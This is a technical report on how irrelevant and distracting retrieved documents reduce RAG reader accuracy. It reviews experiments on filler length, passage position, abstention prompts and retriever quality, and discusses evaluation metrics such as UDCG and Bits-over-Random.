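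The damage appears in a third group, called intrusion heads, which shift some of their attention from the question to the unrelated sentence. As a result, they add support for words like "Computers" and pass on less of the question's support for "Berlin". The unrelated sentence does little to oppose "Berlin" directly.

Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost across four other tasks. But on the fact-completion task, a similar block on twenty heads barely changed the probability of the correct word in most of the models. The intrusion heads are therefore only part of the explanation.

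### How far does this apply to retrieval?

The fact-completion test differs greatly from a normal RAG prompt. The researchers asked base models to supply a single next word and gave them no oracle document, so the answer came from memory. The short sentences were also the most damaging ones available for each fact. When the researchers chose sentences at random, the pattern remained but the damage was smaller.

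The weakening probably doesn't often change an answer the model knows well, since the base version of Gemma that Yeh and Li tested still answered most easy questions correctly with a random passage in its prompt.

Two of the four other tasks in the paper are closer to retrieval. Kukreja and colleagues kept the supporting passages for HotpotQA questions and added Wikipedia paragraphs that didn't support the answer. For medical questions from PubMedQA, they kept the supporting abstract and added others. Accuracy fell on both tasks even though the evidence was available. However, some of the added texts may have been on the same subject as the question, and those would count as distracting under this report's definitions.

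Their arithmetic test shows that irrelevant text can also hurt large models. Adding one unneeded sentence to a word problem lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the first token of the answer from 57.8% to 40.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 90.0% to 84.0%. Such sentences often add another number to the problem, which makes them easier to mistake for relevant information than a passage about poor book sales would be in a question about the Millennium Falcon.

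### What length adds

When Kukreja and colleagues added up to 300 tokens of unrelated text, the correct word's score fell over about the first 50 and then levelled off. Something else must cause the losses that continue over thousands of tokens.

Du and colleagues studied these longer prompts. In one test, they gave Mistral-7B school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and put essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham between the evidence and the question. The first row of the table gives the model's accuracy in percent. The second row gives its accuracy when it first copied out the information it needed, then answered from a new prompt containing only that copy and the question.

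| Tokens of filler | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Copied the evidence first | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

The first 3,750 tokens of filler lowered the score by 21 points, and the next 22,500 lowered it by another 14. Copying the evidence first prevented most of the loss, so the model could usually find what it needed but had trouble solving the problem with the filler still in its prompt. Copying also raised the score by nearly 6 points when there was no filler, so some of its benefit is unrelated to length.

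The position of the evidence doesn't explain all of the harm. Du and colleagues replaced the filler with blank space and put it at the start of the prompt, so that the evidence came right before the question. With 30,000 blank tokens, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for Mistral. Liu later found that blank space is unusually harmful filler, so ordinary prose might have reduced accuracy less in this position.

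Accuracy varied less in larger models. On GSM8K, Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 points higher with blank filler than without it. Its accuracy on a set of programming tasks fell by 11.0 points with 7,500 blank tokens, but by only 1.8 with 30,000. If length alone caused the changes, they should grow with the amount of filler, so these results suggest that part of the variation has another cause.

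Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on two sets of questions with accompanying documents, which is closer to what a RAG reader does. As the prompt grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on the easier set and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the harder one. Some of the added documents may have been related to the questions, so irrelevant text may not explain all of the loss. Even so, GPT-4o lost far less accuracy when the prompt grew 32-fold than Mistral lost on mathematics problems when 3,750 tokens of essays were added.

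### When the type of filler makes no difference

The evidence for "no difference" comes from much newer models. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. Each prompt listed scientific papers and the works they cite. The model had to work out whether a chain of citations connected two papers, which of several papers a chain could reach, or how many papers a chain could reach in total.

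Tran and Saparov padded the prompts with code, essays, books, Wikipedia text or other groups of papers that had no citation links to the original ones. They report that the type of filler did not reliably change accuracy. The papers date from April 2026 or later, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the citation links in training.

Irrelevant text may still do harm, because a comparison of five kinds of filler can show that they have similar effects, but not that they have none. Many of the tasks were also too hard for a drop in accuracy to be visible. On yes-or-no questions that required long chains, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing. Four of the eight models got every counting question wrong, so filler couldn't lower their scores on those questions.

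The prompts contained distracting text even without filler. To prevent shortcuts, every prompt included at least one separate group of papers in the same format as the relevant ones, and false trails led away from the correct chain. Similarly, in Luo and colleagues' long-document test, much of the distraction came from the source document itself. Because the task already had so many distractors, using more citation lists as filler instead of an essay may add little difficulty.

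### Position and permission to abstain

Much of the disagreement among the older results comes from where the oracle passage was placed. Adding eighteen random passages lowered Llama2's score by less than 1 point when the oracle passage was nearest the question, but by 27 points when it was in the middle. Mazuryk and colleagues found small losses in newer reader models with the oracle passage nearest the question, so their results may understate the harm in a system that puts its best result first.

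Yeh and Li shuffled their passages, and three random ones made little difference on easy TriviaQA questions. But position probably matters less in prompts of only four passages, since even with Llama2, a single random passage lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount whether it came before or after the oracle passage.

The option to abstain matters most when the oracle document is missing, as when a lone irrelevant passage leads a reader to refuse. Mazuryk and colleagues tried another prompt that told readers to reply "Unsure about answer" if they weren't sure. With the oracle passage present, adding 14 random passages then lowered Llama2's score by 5.0 points, but lowered the scores of Llama3, Mistral and Falcon3 by only 0.5 to 1.3 points and raised Qwen2.5's by 2.2. Every reader scored lower than under the revised prompt without this option, even with no random passages, but the option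 didn't make the newer readers much more sensitive to irrelevant text.

### Does prior knowledge protect the reader?

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) added ten irrelevant documents to ten retrieved ones on three sets of multiple-choice questions. It tested several retrieval methods, most of them with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader. Without any documents, the reader correctly answered 88% of the questions on ODEX (programming tasks), 47% on DialFact (checking claims made in conversation) and 21% on LCA (questions about a large software project).

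The irrelevant documents did not affect performance on ODEX, but they sharply reduced it for most methods on the other two sets. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a reader with good knowledge of the subject is less sensitive to irrelevant text.

That is plausible, but the ODEX result has a simpler explanation. Ordinary retrieval slightly lowered accuracy on ODEX, from 88% to 86%, but raised it on LCA from 21% to 76%. ODEX therefore had no retrieval benefit to lose when extra documents buried the useful ones. The "irrelevant" documents for LCA also came from the same software project as the questions, so some of them were probably distracting.

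Yeh and Li's TriviaQA test allows a comparison of hard and easy questions within one set, which avoids differences between subjects. Three random passages did more harm on hard questions than on easy ones for Gemma and Llama4, but not for Qwen. The test had few hard questions, so it only weakly supports the idea that a model's existing knowledge reduces the harm from irrelevant passages.

Questions about invented events would give a cleaner test. For *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 15 fictional sequences of news events, with articles and multiple-choice questions about them. The people and organizations don't exist, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. GPT-4 Turbo could answer many older questions from a real news quiz without any documents.

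Glockner and colleagues also recorded which facts each article contains, so experimenters can add articles they know to be unrelated while keeping the evidence the same. If accuracy then falls, the reader must be using the evidence less well, since it had no memory of the events to begin with.

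## What do the differences say about how the retriever failed?

When a RAG system answers wrongly, its retriever may have missed the oracle document, or it may have found the document along with distracting ones. If the model names the wrong owner of the Millennium Falcon, the passage about the card game may be missing from the prompt, or it may be there among four other passages about the ship. Retrieving more documents may fix the first problem by supplying the missing passage, but it makes the second worse by adding more distracting ones.

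The system's accuracy doesn't show whether the retriever missed the oracle document or returned other documents that led to wrong answers. Recall shows how often the oracle document is missing, but not how much the other documents reduce accuracy.

### Splitting a system's loss

The four prompts of a matched swap supply the missing measurements. The invented scores used earlier to illustrate the swap were 80% with the oracle document alone, 76% with irrelevant documents added, 64% with distracting documents added, and 20% with distracting documents alone. Suppose that an equally invented retriever finds the oracle document for 75% of questions. If r is the recall and A is the accuracy with each kind of prompt, the system's expected accuracy is

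r × A(oracle plus distracting) + (1 − r) × A(distracting alone) = 0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 20 = 53%

A retriever that always returned the oracle document and nothing else would give 80%. The 27 lost points have three parts:

| Cause | Calculation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 80 − 76 | 4 |
| Competition | 76 − 64 | 12 |
| Missing evidence | 0.25 × (64 − 20) | 11 |

Competition costs slightly more than missing evidence here, even though the retriever misses the oracle document for a quarter of the questions.

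The share of the loss attributed to each cause depends partly on the method of counting. The table counts the losses from length and competition for every question, including those with no oracle document in the prompt. Another method separates the questions by whether the retriever found an oracle document. Correctness drops by 16 points on the 75% of questions with one, which contributes 12 points to the total loss, and by 60 points on the other 25%, which contributes 15. The total is still 27 points, but this method attributes 15 of them to missing evidence instead of 11.

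The formula also assumes that the questions the retriever misses are as hard for the reader as those where it succeeds. They are probably harder, since obscure or many-sided questions are difficult both to search for and to answer. A more careful test measures A(oracle plus distracting) on the questions where the retriever succeeded and A(distracting alone) on those where it failed. For questions with several steps, r should be the share for which the retriever found every necessary document. Average recall counts finding half the evidence as partial success, even though that half may be useless without the rest.

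Builders can also swap documents in their own system's prompts. When the retriever found the oracle document, they can replace the distracting documents with irrelevant ones of the same length. The gain in correct answers measures how much the distracting documents were hurting. When the retriever missed the oracle document, they can add it in place of one of the distracting documents, and the gain measures how much the miss hurt.

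### When cleaner results are worth as much as higher recall

With the same invented scores, each extra percentage point of recall adds 0.44 points of accuracy. Replacing the distracting documents with irrelevant ones adds 12 points of accuracy on the questions where the retriever found the oracle document. The table compares perfect recall with results free of distracting documents for three retrievers.

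| Recall | Accuracy now | Gain from perfect recall | Gain from clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.2% | 30.8 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 53.0% | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 95% | 61.8% | 2.2 | 11.4 |

The two gains are equal when (1 − r) × 44 = r × 12, which gives a recall of about 79%. At lower recall, finding more oracle documents could improve correctness more than removing distracting ones, and at higher recall the reverse is true. At 75% recall, removing all distracting documents would improve correctness about as much as raising recall by 20 percentage points.

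The calculation holds accuracy at 20% when the oracle document is missing, but cleaner retrieval results would change those prompts too. Yeh and Li's tests with a single useless passage suggest that the reader would give fewer wrong answers and abstain more often, so its accuracy could rise or fall.

Retrieving more documents changes both parts of the formula. Suppose that going from five documents to ten raises recall from 75% to 80% but lowers accuracy with the oracle document present from 64% to 61%. Overall accuracy then falls slightly, from 53% to 0.80 × 61 + 0.20 × 20 = 52.8%, but a team that tracked only recall would count the change as an improvement.

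### Missed pages and crowded pages

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, measured both failures in recent models. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions about charts, tables and page layouts in PDFs. Annotators wrote the questions and marked the pages that support each answer, called gold pages. On 1,452 test questions, the models received images of the gold pages, the three pages a retriever ranked highest within the right PDF, or every page, with long documents processed in batches. The table gives accuracy in percent, with half credit for partly correct answers.

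| Reader | No document | Gold pages | Top 3 pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |

GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models each lost 6 to 8 points with retrieved pages, mainly because evidence was missing. Sourati and colleagues set aside the chart questions, whose documents have only one page, and divided the rest by whether the top three pages included every gold page. When every gold page was included, these models scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with gold pages alone. When at least one was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower.

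The Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Even when all the gold pages were among the three retrieved, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. This was the case for 886 of the 1,039 questions (85%), which accounted for 83% to 88% of the Gemini models' total loss. On average, then, missing a gold page lowered their scores about as much as retrieving it alongside other pages. In 87% of the errors they made with all the gold pages present, they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

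That is a surprisingly large loss from one or two extra pages. Sourati and colleagues attribute it to interference from the added pages, and point out that the gap disappears on chart questions, where both prompts contain the same single page. But the chart prompts never contain several images, so this check can't rule out a general weakness with prompts that do. A test with irrelevant pages in place of the retrieved ones would help separate the two explanations.

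The Gemini and GPT-5.5 tests used the ColQwen2 retriever, which found 88.3% of gold pages in its top three results. The Claude and GPT-6 Astra tests used ColPali, which found 82.9%. Part of the difference between the readers' overall losses therefore comes from the retrievers, but that doesn't explain why Gemini did so badly with complete evidence.

Sourati and colleagues calculated that missed pages caused 5.1 of the 8.0 points that GPT-5.4 lost. They divided the questions by whether retrieval succeeded, so this figure includes any harm from the other pages when a gold page was missing.

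### Removing gold pages and adding others

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) varied which pages the model received instead of sorting a retriever's results. The main reader was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that received each page as both text and an image. On 358 questions with several gold pages, it answered 39.2% correctly when it had all of them. Removing the gold page that a retriever ranked lowest reduced this to 18.5%, and removing the highest-ranked one reduced it to 15.9%.

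Adding pages lowered accuracy less than removing gold pages did, though the losses are not directly comparable because the removal test used only questions with several gold pages. With all the gold pages present, adding the three highest-ranked non-gold pages lowered accuracy by 6.3 points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.8), and adding 18 lowered it by 11.2. Gemma-3-12B lost 7.3 and 15.7 points. As in the experiments on shares of distracting text, the first few pages caused much of the loss.

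The researchers then repeated the test with the lowest-ranked pages of the same document, so the comparison is close to a matched swap. In the table, "broken" is the share of all answers that became wrong when the pages were added, and "repaired" is the share that became right. All figures are percentages.

| Pages added | Highest-ranked: correct | Broken / repaired | Lowest-ranked: correct | Broken / repaired |
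|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7 | – | 54.7 | – |
| 3 | 48.4 | 13.3 / 7.0 | 49.4 | 9.5 / 4.2 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 12.9 / 7.4 | 48.9 | 9.9 / 4.1 |
| 7 | 48.6 | 13.4 / 7.4 | 49.6 | 9.5 / 4.4 |

When the number of pages was the same, the two kinds of page lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. Accuracy alone doesn't show that pages resembling the question turned more correct answers wrong but also corrected more wrong ones. They may have corrected more because some contained a definition or heading that helped the reader interpret the gold page.

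Competition therefore seems to have almost no effect, but the low-ranked pages are a weak control because they come from the same report as the gold page, and many are probably on the same subject. Some documents have only nine pages, so their seven highest-ranked and seven lowest-ranked extra pages are almost the same. Pages from an unrelated document would give a better estimate of the length effect.

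### The right file but the wrong page

Whether a retriever has found the oracle document can depend on whether "document" means a file, a page or a passage. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) tested this in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, using 150 questions about US company filings. They split the filings into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and gave the top five to the reader, Qwen2.5-7B.

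Two added oracle conditions restrict what the retriever searches. "Oracle document" retrieval searches only the filing that contains the answer, and "oracle page" retrieval searches only the gold pages of that filing. In the oracle-document condition, the retriever must still find the right page, so the condition doesn't guarantee an oracle document in the usual sense. Both conditions used BGE-M3, a dense retriever. The last column covers only the 50 questions with a numerical answer.

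| Search | Right filing in top 5 | Gold pages in top 5 | Correct numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3, all filings | 88% | 34% | – |
| Best standard method | 93% | 46% | 12% |
| Trained page search | 95% | 55% | 30% |
| Oracle document | 100% | 60% | 26% |
| Oracle page | 100% | 100% | 34% |

With BGE-M3, the top five chunks included at least one from the right filing for 88% of questions but covered only 34% of the gold pages. Limiting the search to the right filing raised the share of gold pages found to 60%. Chunks from other filings therefore account for 26 of the 66 percentage points missing from page recall, and failure to find the page within the right filing accounts for the other 40. Annual reports repeat the same headings and tables every year, so a chunk from the wrong year can look almost identical to the right one.

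The trained page search first ranks whole pages with a model fine-tuned on similar questions, then searches for chunks in the top 20 pages. On the numerical questions, the trained page search found 81% of the gold pages even though it had to search every filing, while the oracle-document search found 68%. Using the trained page search led to 15 correct numbers out of 50, compared with 13 using the oracle-document search, but this difference is too small to mean much.

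Even with the search limited to the gold pages, the reader gave only 17 correct numbers, so the retriever can't have caused most of the 33 errors. This condition supplies the missing page, removes the other pages and usually shortens the prompt, all at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

### Why better retrievers can return worse distractors

A retriever's mistakes become more convincing as it improves. For the Falcon question, a weak retriever might return a passage about birds of prey. A strong one would exclude that passage, and any mistake it made would more likely be a passage about the ship's ownership, which is also more likely to mislead the reader.

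Amiraz and colleagues tested this with their distracting effect score, which is the probability that a reader answers from a passage that lacks the answer. They averaged the score at each rank. For every search method and all seven readers, the average was highest at the top of the results and fell steadily at lower ranks. Adding a reranker raised the average score in the top five positions.

They also cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which readers made more mistakes with irrelevant passages from strong retrievers than with those from weak ones. That result comes from the readers' answers, so it doesn't depend on the distracting effect score.

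The harm from these passages must be weighed against the benefit of finding more oracle documents. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, report figures for both on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The table gives the percentage of questions whose results included at least one hard distractor (one scoring above 0.8), and the percentage that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when given the results in ranked order.

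| Search | Hard distractor in top 5 | Hard distractor in top 10 | Correct with top 5 | Correct with top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 54.7 |
| BM25 and reranker | 49.3 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| BGE, a dense retriever | 49.8 | 62.8 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| BGE and reranker | 52.7 | 65.5 | 68.5 | 70.2 |

The better searches returned more hard distractors and still produced more correct answers. Replacing BM25 with BGE put a hard distractor in the top five for another 12.7% of questions, but accuracy rose by 16.8 points. In the same paper's controlled tests, one hard distractor among five passages lowered accuracy by about 6 points, so the extra distractors would lower overall accuracy by less than 1 point. The benefit was far larger than the harm in this comparison, although the paper calls retrieval a "double-edged sword".

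The reranker moved some hard distractors from lower ranks into the top five. It only reordered the first 25 results, so the share of questions with a hard distractor somewhere in those 25 was the same with and without it.

Retrievers tend to rank both oracle passages and hard distractors near the top, which makes them difficult to separate by position. Cuconasu and colleagues tried placing the highest-ranked passages either where each reader used evidence best or where distracting passages did the least harm. Neither arrangement was significantly better than a random order.

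### What recall at k misses

Recall at k is the same whether the other documents are harmless or misleading. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six readers one relevant passage with either four weak distractors or four hard ones. The hard distractors lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Recall, precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) and the usual ranking measures were the same for both sets.

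Recall can also count a poor retrieval as a success. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between recall of the right document and human evaluators' scores, compared with 0.35 for the study's preferred recall measure. One reason may be that, as in the filings experiment, a retriever that finds the right file often misses the right page.

Trappolini and colleagues propose a measure called UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain), which subtracts points for distracting passages. Each passage has a utility u, calculated in the same way as the distracting effect score. It counts as positive if the passage is relevant and negative if it isn't. For k passages, the simpler version of the measure is

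UDCG = σ[(sum of positive utilities + γ × sum of negative utilities) / k], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

They set γ to 1/3, so a distracting passage subtracts a third of what an equally strong relevant passage adds. In an invented example, a relevant passage has a utility of 0.9. Adding four weak distractors at −0.1 each gives a score of σ(0.153) = 0.54, while adding four hard ones at −0.9 each gives σ(−0.06) = 0.49. The scores, which can only range from 0.42 to 0.73, are useful for comparing sets of results but are not estimates of accuracy.

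UDCG's correlation with answer accuracy was up to 36% higher than that of the traditional measures across five question sets and six readers. However, it treats any answer given from a relevant passage as correct, which is doubtful: Trappolini and colleagues say they saw no exceptions in early tests, but Yeh and Li found many. UDCG also adds up passages independently, so a second copy of the same evidence raises the score as much as new evidence would. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) proposes another measure, which ignores order and compares the graded usefulness of the retrieved set with the best possible for that question.

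### Correcting recall for chance

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for the fact that retrieving more documents makes success easier. Their measure, Bits-over-Random, is

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of questions for which the top k contain at least one relevant document. P_rand is the share expected if the k documents were drawn at random. If R of the collection's N documents are relevant, P_rand is 1 minus the probability that a random draw misses all of them:

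P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from N. A score of 3 bits means the retriever succeeds 2³ = 8 times as often as chance, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

The measure is most useful when many documents are relevant. In 20 Newsgroups, which has 11,314 messages, Repantis and colleagues counted every message in the right category as relevant, about 572 per question. BM25 succeeded on 94% of questions at k = 10, for a score of 1.22 bits. At k = 100 it succeeded on all of them, but random selection would have succeeded on about 99%, so the score fell to 0.01. Repantis and colleagues also report, from 50 questions per setting, that a language model's accuracy can fall substantially at k = 100. Random selection can also succeed often in a small archive. If 10 of 200 files are relevant, a random 60 will include at least one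 of them about 97% of the time.

Most question-answering collections have millions of passages and only a few that are relevant. With one relevant passage per question, P_rand is k/N, and the formula becomes

BoR = log₂(recall) + log₂(N / k)

Halving k then adds one bit to the BoR score, as does doubling recall, regardless of how much either change helps a reader. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.84 million web passages, BM25 had a recall of 85.7% at k = 1,000 and a BoR score of 12.89, while the neural retriever SimLM had 98.7% and 13.09. Repantis and colleagues describe such systems as nearly indistinguishable in selectivity, but with the invented scores above, 13 more points of recall would raise accuracy by 5.7 points. BoR also treats an irrelevant passage about birds as no better or worse than a hard distractor. It is useful for detecting when k is so large that success is trivial, but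 it is a poor guide to which retriever will produce more correct answers.

### Choosing documents with the reader in mind

A retriever can also take distraction into account when it selects documents. In *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever called LDAR to balance finding the evidence against avoiding distracting passages, according to what a particular reader can handle. LDAR selects contiguous bands of the ranked list instead of always taking the first k passages, which the paper reports was critical to learning a good strategy. On six benchmarks, LDAR gave better results than supplying the whole context, but it also used fewer tokens, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding distraction.

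Trappolini and colleagues got significantly more correct answers when they picked the top k passages by utility instead of by ordinary relevance labels. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that, when the reader and the number of documents are fixed, filtering helps mainly by changing which documents enter the prompt rather than their order.

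### Could the reader be at fault?

The harm from distracting documents depends on both the retriever and the reader. A builder could fairly attribute the competition effect to the reader, since a good reader should ignore these documents, but the practical question is which component is easier to improve.

Sourati and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 the same top three pages retrieved by ColQwen2. Compared with gold pages alone, Gemini lost 18.7 points and GPT-5.5 lost 4.7. The retriever's mistakes were the same for both, so a different reader would avoid much of Gemini's loss without any change to the search. A small loss doesn't always mean the reader is robust, though. Gemma 3 12B lost only 2.1 points, but it answered just 39.1% of questions correctly with the gold pages, so it had less to lose.

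When a model is given only the oracle document, its errors can't come from other documents. The best model in *VELD-QA* scored 81.7% with gold pages, and some of the remaining errors were reading errors. When the researchers added hand-made transcriptions of the relevant tables to the same pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points. On tables in financial reports, it rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. The evidence was already in the prompt, but the model couldn't read it reliably from the image.

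The model's instructions can also cause refusals that a builder might mistake for the retriever missing the right pages. In *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, telling Qwen3-VL-8B to reply "Not answerable" when the evidence lacked the answer reduced its accuracy with gold pages from 52.5% to 41.4% and raised the share of answerable questions it refused from 6.2% to 27.7%. Asking the model to reason step by step before deciding restored its accuracy to 53.0%, but barely helped Gemma-3-12B.

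Another approach is to classify the wrong answers. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on company filings, with the correct context and with retrieved context, and sorted their errors into 13 types, including retrieval errors. Such labels are good evidence of what went wrong in an answer, such as a figure from the wrong year, but weaker evidence of the cause. A reader may give last year's figure when this year's filing is missing or when both filings are in the prompt. Adding the missing filing, or removing the extra one, would show which of these caused the error.

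When the oracle document is missing, even a better reader can answer correctly only if it learned the answer in training or can infer it from the other documents. Otherwise the best it can do is abstain. A made-up answer is a reader error on top of the retrieval error, so a builder should count wrong answers and abstentions separately in the "distracting alone" condition.
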